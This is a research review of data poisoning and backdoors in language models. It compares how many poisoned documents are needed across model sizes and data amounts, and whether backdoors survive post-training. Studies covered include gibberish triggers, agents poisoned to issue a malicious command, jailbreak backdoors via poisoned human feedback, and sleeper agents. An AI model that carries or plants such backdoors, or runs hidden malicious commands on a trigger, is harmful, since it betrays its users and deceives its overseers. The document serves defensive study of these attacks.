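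The existing evidence leans towards larger models learning faster in general. They often learned Wan's mislabelled sentiment and Fu's brand mentions better than smaller models did, and neither task requires a model to abandon its safety training. Borkar and colleagues also found that larger models memorise more of their ordinary fine-tuning data. The largest coefficient in Bowen's regression was for harmful requests, where the removal of safety training matters most, but the three coefficients are not directly comparable because the scores measure different things.

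If the cause is a special weakness, developers might be able to fix it with better safety training, but if it is faster learning, they would not want to remove it, since it is one of the reasons for building larger models. Wan's team found that stopping training after two epochs instead of ten cut the attack's success rate from 92.8% to 21.4%, because the model learned the poison more slowly than the ordinary tasks. Stopping early also lowered accuracy on those tasks by 4.5%.

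## Poisoning during pretraining: fixed number or fixed share

Developers normally pretrain larger models on more data, so any effect of greater sample efficiency occurs alongside the dilution of poisoned examples by clean ones. Souly and colleagues increased model size and data together and found that the number of poisoned examples needed for an attack stayed nearly constant. This contradicts the earlier assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the data, but the result alone doesn't show whether sample efficiency and dilution cancelled out or both had little effect.

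### Seventy-two training runs

Earlier work on pretraining usually fixed the share of poisoned data. In 2024, for example, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and trained models of every size on the same number of tokens. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly's team used.

Souly and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data at random. They also trained the two smaller models on half as much data and on twice as much. They ran each of the eight combinations of model size and data amount with all three poison counts and three random seeds, for a total of 72 runs.

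The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. The team chose it partly because they could test for it at any point in pretraining, whereas a behaviour such as complying with harmful requests can be measured only after fine-tuning. At regular intervals they had each model continue 300 excerpts of clean text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets. A perplexity of 400 means the model was about as uncertain of each token as if it were choosing evenly among 400 tokens. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably degraded.

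With 100 poisoned documents the attack failed at every size, and with 250 or 500 it succeeded at every size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the arithmetic for 250 of them is

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035% for the smallest model

420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016% for the largest model

The share was therefore about 22 times lower for the largest model. If the attack had needed a constant share, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest.

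Anthropic published graphs of how the backdoor developed during training. The table gives approximate readings from those graphs for the runs with 250 poisoned documents and the recommended amount of data.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison share | Poisoned documents processed when gibberish began | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 1 token in 29,000 | 190 | 240 |
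| 2 billion | 40 billion | 1 in 95,000 | 110 | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 1 in 330,000 | 140 to 150 | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 1 in 620,000 | 140 to 150 | 400 to 500 |

The smallest model learned the backdoor last and most weakly, even though its data had the highest share of poison. Its training may have ended too soon, since only about 60 poisoned documents remained when it started producing gibberish. With 500 poisoned documents, all four models learned the backdoor at about the same point, between roughly the 125th and the 275th document, and ended with similar rises in perplexity.

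These graphs also suggest why 100 documents failed. No model began to produce gibberish until it had processed at least 100 or so, and then the change was rapid. Wang found a similarly abrupt change when models learned individual tokens in ordinary text.

Comparing the runs with 250 and 500 poisoned documents also tests whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. By the 150th poisoned document, a model had processed 60% of its training data in a 250-document run but only 30% in a 500-document run, so the poison share up to that point was twice as high in the 500-document run. Yet after the same number of poisoned documents, the backdoor's strength was similar in both runs, especially for the larger models.

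### Documents or gradient steps

The main runs can't show whether poisoning a model requires a certain number of poisoned documents or a certain number of training steps that contain them. The poisoned documents were scattered randomly, so nearly every one would have fallen in its own step.

To separate the two, Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from a checkpoint halfway through its pretraining. They used the backdoor that switches a model's output from English to German. Each batch held 1,024 passages. They varied the share of poison in a poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often a poisoned batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth step).

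When the share of poisoned passages in a poisoned batch was held fixed, the model needed almost the same number of them whether or not clean batches came in between. When that share was higher, the model needed many more poisoned passages in total. A batch with 10% poison holds about 102 poisoned passages and one with 50% holds 512, but this fivefold increase only slightly reduced the number of steps the model needed.

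This led the team to suggest that a model has to take a certain number of gradient steps on poisoned data before it learns the behaviour. This may be because the gradients for all the passages in a batch are computed on the same version of the model. A second poisoned passage in the same batch therefore mostly repeats the first one's update, while one in the next batch can add to what the model has just learned. The team left the gradient-step hypothesis for further work and expected it to matter little for real attacks, in which few poisoned documents would share a batch.

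The number of steps needed is not fixed either. In another experiment with the same Pythia model, four batches made up entirely of poison, or 4,096 poisoned passages, were enough for a high attack success rate. In the main runs, with about one poisoned document per step, the gibberish began after 110 to 190 documents. The two experiments used different models and backdoors, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that putting a thousand times more poison into each step divides the number of steps needed by a few dozen and multiplies the number of documents by about as much.

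The experiment with fully poisoned batches started from three checkpoints, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the 143,000 steps in Pythia's original pretraining. With the same learning rate at each checkpoint, the models learned the backdoor equally quickly, even though the last had already processed four times as much clean text as the first. But all the clean text came before the poison, so the experiment did not test dilution in the usual sense, where clean and poisoned documents are mixed.

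In these runs, the backdoored model kept to English when there was no trigger, although it sometimes switched to German after a phrase that resembled the trigger. A poisoned model scored within about one percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks.

### How clean training wears a backdoor down

Souly and colleagues also measured how further training on clean data affects a fully established backdoor. They trained Pythia on three mixtures of clean and poisoned data until the attack success rate was close to 100%, then continued on clean data alone for at least 1,700 steps. The success rate fell slowly, in a pattern that depended on the mixture. With one mixture, it dropped quickly at first, but after 3,000 steps it was higher than with another mixture, where the early decline had been slower. Because they tested only three mixtures, the team drew no conclusion about which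 kind of poisoning lasts longest.

They also poisoned the checkpoint at 142,000 steps with five full batches and then trained it on clean data for the remaining 995 steps of the original schedule. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so it dropped about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. The model also soon stopped responding to phrases that resembled the trigger, which made the backdoor harder to find by accident.

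Such slow forgetting could explain why dilution made so little difference in the main runs. With batches of 2 million tokens, 250 poisoned documents would be about 24 steps apart for the smallest model and 520 steps apart for the largest. If forgetting is logarithmic, a model would forget only a little more over the longer gap. However, the team measured forgetting in a model that had already trained on thousands of poisoned passages. A model that has trained on only ten may forget much faster, as the narrow models in Huang and colleagues' experiments did with their rare task.

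Training directly against the planted behaviour removed it far more efficiently. When the team fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, the success rate fell almost to zero within 250 steps. About 100 such examples cut the rate to below 30% in a version of GPT-3.5-turbo that the team had poisoned during fine-tuning. The examples did not need to contain the trigger, but the developer would have to know which behaviour to train against.

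### Fine-tuning with a hundred times more clean data

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can vary the amount of clean data over a much wider range. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. They used training sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples and trained each model for one pass over its set. When the poisoned examples were spread at random through the training set, the number needed for a given attack success rate hardly changed as the set grew.

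Most of the additional data had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. For every poisoned example, the training set contained one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal, and the rest was harmless instructions. With 100 poisoned examples, a set of 1,000 had 100 refusals and 800 harmless examples, while a set of 100,000 had 100 refusals and 99,800 harmless examples. The experiment shows that unrelated data dilutes this poison very little, but it did not test the effect of adding a hundred times more refusals.

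The team repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. For the language switch, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to reach a success rate above 80%, whether the set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate had a larger effect than set size. In sets of 1,000 examples, cutting the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

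The order of the data also mattered. When all the harmful requests, with and without the trigger, came first, later training on harmless examples mostly removed the backdoor. When they came last, 100 poisoned examples were enough to plant the backdoor but 20 were not, even though 20 were enough in a model that had not yet trained on the harmless examples. Cutting the number of harmless examples before the poison from 10,000 to 1,000 reduced the number of poisoned examples needed. The team had no good explanation for why early clean training made the model harder to poison. This effect conflicts with the Pythia result, where earlier clean training made no difference.

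In an appendix, Souly and colleagues searched for formulas that link the attack success rate to the poison count, k, and the size of the training set, n. For the language switch in GPT-3.5-turbo they found

success rate = (2 / n)^(0.9^k)

As k grows, 0.9^k shrinks towards zero, so the success rate approaches 1. Solving for the number of poisoned examples gives

k = ln[ln(n / 2) / ln(1 / success rate)] / ln(1 / 0.9)

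The formula depends on the size of the training set only through the logarithm of a logarithm, which grows extremely slowly. For a success rate of 80%, it gives 32 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and 37 in a set of 100,000. Both figures are below the 50 to 90 that the experiments needed, perhaps because of rounding in the published constants. The ratio between them is more informative because it does not depend on the constant 0.9. A hundred times more data raises the number needed by 17%, or by 11% under the corresponding formula for Llama. At a success rate of 50%, the increases are 25% and 20%.

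A third formula, for the Pythia runs that started from different checkpoints, does not include the amount of clean data. The team cautioned that many formulas would fit equally well and that small changes to the data could produce a different one. The slow growth reasonably describes the range they tested but may not hold beyond it.

### What the runs say about each exponent

In the opening notation, k*, the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs, is proportional to Dᵃ / Nᵇ, where a measures dilution and b measures how much a larger model helps the attacker. If every model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, then D = 20N and

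k* = C × 20ᵃ × N^(a − b)

where C is a constant that depends on the backdoor. A constant k* therefore means that a and b are about equal, whatever their values.

The counts in the main experiment are also compatible with a difference between a and b. At every model size, 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded, so k* was between 100 and 250. It could therefore have risen or fallen by a factor of up to 2.5 while the models grew by a factor of 22, which puts a − b between about −0.3 and 0.3. The old assumption of a fixed share, with a = 1 and b = 0, gives a − b = 1, far outside this range.

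The runs on half and double the data provide information only about a, because the amount of data varied fourfold while model size stayed fixed. These runs are a weak test if only success or failure is counted. The table shows what k* would be for three pairs of exponents, assuming for illustration that k* is 160 at the recommended amount of data.

| Exponents | Half the data | Recommended data | Double the data | Consistent with failure at 100 and success at 250? |
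|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = b = 0 | 160 | 160 | 160 | Yes |
| a = b = 0.5 | 113 | 160 | 226 | Yes |
| a = b = 1 | 80 | 160 | 320 | No |

By this test, a could be anything up to about 0.66. The test therefore can't show whether the amount of data has no effect or whether quadrupling it doubles the number of documents an attacker needs.

The training curves narrow down the exponent a. In Anthropic's graphs, the smallest model began to produce gibberish after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents at all three amounts of data, and the 2-billion-parameter model after about 100 to 200. If a were 0.5, the starting point would have doubled between the half-data and double-data runs, but the graphs show no such shift. An exponent of 0.2 would be much harder to rule out because it would move the starting point by about a third, for example from 150 documents to 200, which is within the spread of the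 curves.

The best evidence that the exponent *a* is small comes from fine-tuning, where data grew a hundredfold. The fitted formulas give increases of 11% to 25%, which correspond to an average exponent of 0.02 to 0.05. Pretraining might differ, since it is much longer and its clean text is much more varied.

There is less evidence about b. The closest comparison with data held fixed is between the smallest model on double data, which trained on 24 billion tokens, and the 2-billion-parameter model on half data, which trained on 20 billion. The larger model seems to have started producing gibberish somewhat sooner. The midpoints of the ranges are 150 documents for the larger model and 200 for the smaller, which gives a b of roughly 0.2, though these are rough readings from noisy curves. The advantage did not continue at larger sizes, since the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models needed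 slightly more documents than the 2-billion-parameter model. The team did not vary the data for those two models, so greater size could have slightly reduced the number of documents needed while dilution slightly increased it.

### Cancellation or two weak effects

The number of poisoned documents needed may stay constant because a larger model learns more from each one, which offsets the larger amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues raise this possibility in their introduction, and later say that their results agree with those of Bowen and colleagues on fine-tuning. They argue that if clean data weakens poisoning at least slightly, greater model size may make poisoning more effective.

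That condition matters because their own experiments found very little dampening. If a is close to zero, b must also be fairly small, or the larger models would have needed noticeably fewer documents. On this second reading, sample efficiency has hardly any dilution to cancel. A few hundred documents are enough because the behaviour is easy to learn and unrelated text hardly interferes with it, which is about equally true of small and large models.

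The second reading fits the gibberish backdoor better. The half-data and double-data runs, the spacing of the Pythia batches and the fine-tuning sets all varied clean data at a fixed model size, and none showed a large effect. The theory of Huang and colleagues is also consistent with this reading, since even a small network may be able to learn a behaviour that depends on one strong feature. However, "fairly small" covers a wide range. If a is zero, the main runs are still consistent with a b of up to 0.3, at which a tenfold larger model would need only half as many poisoned documents.

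The earlier evidence would predict modest effects of this kind. By a rough estimate from the scaling law of Videau and colleagues, a model twenty times larger might need a fifth fewer poisoned documents. Testing only 100, 250 and 500 documents could not reveal a difference that small. Dilution may also matter more for other things a model could learn, such as the inserted passages that Wei and colleagues studied.

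As in fine-tuning, the learning rate could hide an effect of model size. The larger models may have been pretrained at lower rates, in which case they might have learned more from each document than the smaller models had the rates been equal. This matters for the claim that larger networks are not inherently more sensitive. It is unimportant to an attacker, because developers will keep choosing rates to suit each model.

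Anthropic's summary states that model size does not matter for poisoning success. This holds for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, but the experiment never compared all four sizes on the same data. A constant count means that an attacker needs just as many poisoned documents for a larger model. Attacks become easier as models grow, as the paper concludes, only because a larger corpus offers more places to publish those documents. Anthropic notes that attackers were already limited mainly by getting their text into the training data, not by how much of it they could write.

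A better test would train several model sizes on the same corpus, vary the amount of data separately at each size, and use more closely spaced poison counts. If each count were 25% above the last, a fourfold range of data would determine a to within about 0.16, and a twentyfold range to within about 0.07. Widening the range of data would help more than adding further counts, but it would be expensive, because training a 13-billion-parameter model on double the data takes 520 billion tokens per run.

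### Evidence from other attacks

No independent group seems to have repeated the 72 pretraining runs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents the same result, but the institute was a partner in the original work. The closest checks are experiments with other kinds of poisoning, and their results conflict on whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data matters.

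*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs. It also found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, although its backdoor needed at least 750 of them. In *Phantom Transfer*, however, the success of a fine-tuning attack that shifted a model's preferences followed the poisoned share. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* says this result complicates the earlier finding.

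One difference is that the preference attack did not need a trigger. A backdoor with a rare trigger changes what a model does in a situation that clean data almost never covers, so little of the clean data counteracts it. When poison changes a model's ordinary behaviour, every clean example of that behaviour counteracts it. This is only a partial explanation, because *Homeopathic Learning* describes a case in which adding clean data strengthened a poison that had no trigger.

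The poisoned share of the training data also matters when the damage is general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* measured how much corrupted training text worsens a model's predictions on clean text, and found that perplexity rose approximately as a power of the poisoned share. Larger models were more sensitive, and sensitivity also changed during training. An attacker who wanted to make a model worse at everything would therefore need more poison as the corpus grew, even if planting a hidden trigger for gibberish still took only a few hundred documents.

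The figure of 250 documents applies only to simple behaviours. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make models run a malicious command, and 250 documents had no effect at any of the three sizes they tested. So even if one backdoor needs a constant number of documents as models and data grow, another may need a different number, and the number for a harder one may not stay constant.

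## Complex behaviours and survival through later training

Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant, and the experiments that planted it with 250 documents tested the models during pretraining. If an attacker wants a finished assistant to do something more specific, the behaviour may take more examples to learn, and it has to survive post-training. Souly and colleagues left both questions open. Later work suggests that a harder behaviour can need far more than 250 documents, and that larger models learn it much more readily from the same training data.

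### Early evidence on survival

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments on models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. The team pretrained each model on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison in the main runs. They then turned every model into a chatbot by fine-tuning it on clean sample answers and training it on clean pairs of better and worse answers. They tested four attacks in separate models. Three used a trigger meant to make the model write gibberish, repeat its prompt (a way to steal confidential instructions) or comply with harmful requests, depending on the attack. The fourth had no trigger and made the model favour certain products or false claims in comparisons.

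Three of the attacks survived post-training, but the harmful-request attack did not. With the trigger present, the poisoned models did not consistently give more unsafe answers than clean ones, although their answers often became incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had trained on about 5% of the usual amount of text, may have been too weak to answer harmful requests coherently. Safety training also directly discourages answering such requests, whereas it has little to do with gibberish.

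Gibberish survived post-training when poison made up only 0.001% of the data, or about a million tokens. That is a little over twice the 420,000 tokens in 250 of Souly's documents. Making a behaviour this simple survive post-training doesn't seem to require much more poison.

In these runs, only the prompt-repeating attack clearly grew stronger in larger models. At 604 million parameters, the trigger extracted slightly less of the prompt than a handwritten request did from a clean model, and at larger sizes it extracted more. But larger models are probably better at repeating long passages, so this trend may reflect that ability as much as susceptibility to poison.

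Earlier in 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* that backdoors could survive safety training and were more likely to do so in larger models. As Souly and colleagues point out, the researchers introduced these backdoors by fine-tuning the models on large amounts of malicious data, not during pretraining. The result suggests that larger models retain an established backdoor better, but it doesn't show that they learn one from fewer documents.

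### The same poison at three model sizes

Hu and colleagues tried to plant a harder behaviour through pretraining alone and measured what remained after full, clean post-training. Their models became agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer, and the backdoor was meant to make them issue a malicious one. They pretrained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison. Post-training consisted of fine-tuning on more than 140,000 sample answers, training on about 9,400 safety preference pairs, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. They ran the whole process with three random seeds for each size.

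One kind of trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request. The other was a rare string in unrelated material given to the agent, and was much harder to make work. For each kind, the team ran the finished models 32 times on each of about 1,000 prompts containing the trigger. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of the 32 attempts contained the malicious command. The table gives the average for three seeds, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

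| Trigger | Parameters | Prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts | Success per single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5 to 30.6) | 0.7% (0.0 to 1.7) |
| Easier | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4 to 83.5) | 10.9% (1.5 to 25.7) |
| Easier | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9 to 96.7) | 50.9% (37.2 to 61.8) |
| Harder | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0 to 3.6) | 0.1% (0.0 to 0.2) |
| Harder | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3 to 9.4) | 0.4% (0.0 to 1.1) |
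| Harder | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8 to 20.0) | 1.8% (0.2 to 4.0) |

All three models were trained on the same poison and the same amount of data, so the results suggest that b, the exponent for model size, is above zero for this behaviour. The results don't give b's value, because the main experiment tested only one amount of poison.

Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts succeeds makes sense for a deployed agent, which may encounter the trigger many times. It also makes the differences between models look smaller, because the rate cannot exceed 100%. With the easier trigger, the largest model's 32-attempt rate was seven times the smallest model's, while its single-attempt rate was roughly seventy times as high.

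The two measures together show that the backdoor depended heavily on the prompt. In the most successful 4-billion-parameter run with the harder trigger, 4% of single attempts succeeded. If every prompt had been equally vulnerable, the share with at least one success would have been

1 − 0.96³² = 73%

The model issued the command in about one attempt in five on 20% of the prompts, and never on the other 80%. An attacker would therefore gain more from reaching the agent in many different situations than from repeating the same one.

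Random seeds made a large difference, especially for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. But with the easier trigger, all three models of the largest size did better than all six smaller ones. If size had no effect, the chance of this would be 1 in 84. The evidence is weaker for the harder trigger, because the results for the two larger sizes overlap.

Control tests linked the behaviour to the poison. Models trained in the same way without poison never issued the malicious command, and without the trigger, the poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts after post-training. The poisoned models also did about as well as the clean ones on ordinary tasks. The backdoor worked equally well with versions of the easier trigger that were absent from the poisoned documents. After the first stage of post-training, the largest model's backdoor succeeded in 92.0% of attempts with new versions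 and 92.2% with familiar ones. The larger models had therefore learned a general rule, unlike those in Sobotka's taxonomy experiments, which stored the facts but generalised less.

The attack's success also depends on how the attacker writes the poisoned documents. The table shows the more effective of two approaches. With the other approach and the same share of poison, the largest model's 32-attempt rate was only 3.2% for the easier trigger and zero for the harder one. For the harder trigger, this weaker approach almost never succeeded at any model size, so there is no clear trend to support Hu and colleagues' statement that success rose with size in every configuration.

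### Learning the backdoor and keeping it

The comparison isolates size, but size could help an attacker in several ways. A larger model might learn more from the poison during pretraining, lose less of it during post-training, or be better at using what it has learned. The larger models were also more capable in general after training on the same data.

Hu and colleagues used the same learning rates for all three model sizes, as most of the fine-tuning studies did. Lower rates for the larger models might have narrowed the seventyfold gap, but much of it would remain unexplained.

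It is hard to tell from these runs how much of the backdoor was removed by post-training, because the models had not learned the chat format used in the tests before then. They could have learned the rule and still failed to apply it. Just after pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models' success rate with the easier trigger ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% across seeds. After the first fine-tuning stage, it averaged 92.0%. Fine-tuning on clean data made the backdoor more visible, presumably by teaching the models how to act as agents.

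With the harder trigger, the later stages of preference training and reinforcement learning together reduced average success from 3.1% to 2.1% in the smallest model, from 6.8% to 4.0% in the middle one and from 13.1% to 10.5% in the largest. With the easier trigger, success changed little at any size. Most of the difference between sizes was therefore already present after the first stage. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models retain rare associations better through post-training. That would fit Huang's finding that ordinary text interferes less with rare tasks in larger networks, but larger models may equally have learned more from the poison in the first place.

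Another experiment comes closer to measuring retention alone. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, fine-tuned a backdoor into three coding agents until it worked on all 100 test prompts. After they trained the agents further on clean examples of software work, the backdoor's success rate fell to 8% in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in the 7-billion model and 7% in the 30-billion model. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%.

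Survival therefore didn't rise steadily with size, although this is a poor test of the trend. The largest model belongs to a different family and uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. Planting the backdoor also seems to have damaged it, since the original model solved 33.7% of the tasks on a software benchmark and the backdoored version only 6.7%. With 100 prompts and one attempt at each, the difference between 7% and 8% is too small to be meaningful. The only clear difference is that the 7-billion-parameter model kept more of the backdoor than the other two.

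In both studies, reinforcement learning changed the success rate much less than one might have hoped. This is probably because it adjusts a model based on the answers the model gives in training. Without the trigger, a backdoored model almost never gives the malicious answer, so there is little for the training to discourage. Fine-tuning on clean examples of the same kind of work does more, because it teaches the model what to do in situations where the backdoor would otherwise act.

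What a model learns in post-training can matter more than how much earlier data pushed it the other way. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied this without an attacker or a trigger. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, adding invented documents about AI systems that made up about 1% of the tokens. They then asked each model to choose between an acceptable and a harmful action in a range of scenarios. Documents about badly behaved AI raised the share of harmful choices from 45% to 51%, and documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%.

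After identical post-training, the model that had trained on the bad examples made fewer harmful choices than the baseline, so the damage had not lasted. The benefit of the good examples persisted. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. The experiment shows that even five billion tokens of pretraining data need not leave a lasting harmful effect, but it had only one model size, and a tendency that shows in ordinary answers is much easier to correct than a behaviour that appears only after a trigger.

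### Smaller amounts of poison

The 0.1% poisoning rate in the main experiment by Hu and colleagues amounts to roughly 500,000 documents of about 200 tokens each, 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish experiment. In runs with far fewer poisoned documents, the team trained each model on roughly 25 tokens per parameter. The table shows the percentage of these runs' prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded after all post-training. Each figure comes from a single run, and dashes mark unreported results.

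| Trigger | Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| Easier | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| Easier | 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.0 | – | – |
| Harder | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Harder | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.0 | – | 20.8 |
| Harder | 4 billion | 100 billion | – | 1.4 | 0.8 |

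The attack never worked with 250 documents at any model size, though the team tested that number on the largest model only with the easier trigger. This result is not quite comparable to the gibberish experiment, which used documents about eight times as long. The 250 documents here contained only about 50,000 tokens of poison. The runs with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, are a better match. Their success rate was at most 1.4%, so document length alone doesn't explain the failure.

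The results for 50,000 documents are harder to interpret. If greater size and dilution cancelled out, success should have been about the same in all three models, but it rose 35-fold between the first and second and then fell 26-fold between the second and third. Taken alone, the rise would suggest that size outweighs dilution, while the fall would suggest the opposite.

Chance could account for much of this gap. In the main experiment, three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the harder trigger differed only in their random seed, but their success rates ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%. A lucky run at 1.7 billion parameters and an unlucky one at 4 billion could produce a gap like the one between 20.8% and 0.8%.

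Taking the numbers at face value also leads to an implausible exponent for dilution. Take k* for a success rate of 10% with the harder trigger. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, 50,000 documents were enough. When the same model trained on 100 billion tokens, none of the three runs reached 10% with about 500,000 documents. So k* would have risen more than tenfold while the data grew by a factor of 2.5, which requires

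a > ln(10) / ln(2.5) ≈ 2.5

Even the old assumption that an attacker needs a fixed share of the data corresponds to a = 1. Longer pretraining might make a model harder to poison for some other reason, but an unusually successful run is a simpler explanation.

The 4-billion-parameter runs were similarly uneven. Success was slightly higher with 2,500 documents than with 50,000, even though the corpus was the same size. When the team tested the same two models with the trigger in a different position, the rates were 1.7% with 2,500 documents and 0.4% with 50,000, so the difference probably arose in training and not from chance in sampling the answers. Neither model issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the low rates seem to reflect a weak backdoor.

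No two of these runs differ only in the amount of clean data, so they don't isolate the effect of dilution. The most useful additional experiment would train the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents, repeated with several seeds. The existing experiments show that this attack needs far more than 250 documents, but not whether the number it needs stays constant as models and their training data grow together.

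### How the required number depends on the behaviour

The agent backdoor is harder to learn than the gibberish one, and Hu and colleagues tested it after post-training. Either difference could have raised the number of documents needed. In Zhang's gibberish experiment, about a million tokens of poison were enough for the backdoor to survive post-training, which suggests that surviving post-training alone does not explain the higher number. In the agent experiment, ten times as much poison (50,000 documents) produced success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% with the harder trigger.

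Fine-tuning experiments suggest that harder behaviours need more poisoned examples, even without later clean training. Pallakonda and colleagues trained a backdoor that made a 4-billion-parameter agent add a malicious action to its normal work. It needed at least 750 examples to work on at least 90% of triggered prompts, and runs commonly reached that threshold only from about 1,000. The language switch in GPT-3.5-turbo needed no more than 90 examples to pass 80%. The models, training methods and thresholds differ, but probably not by enough to explain a roughly tenfold gap.

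Near the threshold, the outcome depended largely on chance. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, four runs ended with almost the same training loss, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A single number for k* is therefore a simplification. For a hard behaviour, it would be more accurate to report how many examples give a particular chance of success, though estimating this takes many runs.

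Model size also seems to matter more for the harder behaviour. 250 documents were enough to implant the gibberish backdoor at every size, while the agent backdoor was rare at 0.6 billion parameters and common at 4 billion with the easier trigger. Part of this difference comes from the experimental design, because the larger gibberish models were trained on more data. But it also fits Huang's theory that complex rules need larger networks.

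These thresholds also depend on the attacker's skill. With the easier trigger at 4 billion parameters, one way of writing the documents worked about thirty times as often as another, so a better attack might need fewer documents. But the agent backdoor was fairly simple, because the model only had to reproduce one fixed command. Hu and colleagues did not test behaviours that adapt to the situation, such as adding a different flaw to each program an agent edits. These might require much more poison, a larger model, or both.

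## When clean data weakens a poison and when it strengthens it

Adding clean data can weaken a backdoor, strengthen it, or make little difference, as in most of the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Some poison does almost nothing by itself but starts to work once developers mix it with clean examples. The outcome depends largely on what the clean examples have in common with the poisoned ones.

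### A threshold in preference data

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) attacked a common way of training chatbots. A reward model learns which answers people prefer from pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Rando and Tramèr poisoned some of the pairs by adding a trigger to the request and labeling the more harmful answer as the better one.

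Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs, or 212 of them, was enough to corrupt the reward model. With the trigger present, a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the safer answer higher 42.5% of the time, down from 73.3%. But the finished chatbot learned the backdoor only when about 5% of the pairs were poisoned, at both 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

This result may reflect protection by clean data, but the threshold could equally be a count of about 2,100 poisoned pairs. Each poisoned pair replaced a clean one in a dataset of about 42,500, so the count and the share rose together. Another run suggests that the share matters. The backdoor was weaker with 3% poison and two passes of reinforcement learning than with 5% and one pass, even though the chatbot processed more poisoned prompts in total. This comparison isn't decisive, because the chatbot probably learns less from repeated prompts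 than from new ones.

The threshold also depends on the training method. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) needed only 0.5% poison with direct preference optimisation, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. About the same share corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward model, so their 5% figure may mostly reflect the difficulty of passing a backdoor from the reward model to the chatbot. Fu and colleagues, who also poisoned preference data, found a log-linear relationship between the poison share and the effect of the attack, which suggests a gradual change rather than a sharp threshold.

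### Clean data that removes or confines a behaviour

A clearer case of dilution is subliminal learning, in which a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model through data that seems unrelated to the trait. For example, a teacher instructed to love owls writes lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists may come to prefer owls too. According to *Homeopathic Learning*, by Matt Clarke and colleagues, Simon Schrodi and colleagues found in 2025 that this kind of transfer nearly disappeared when 25% of the data came from a teacher without the trait.

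One clean example for every three biased ones was enough here, but a hundredfold increase in clean data barely affected the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted by fine-tuning. As with *Phantom Transfer*, much of the difference is probably because there is no trigger, so every clean example counteracts the biased ones.

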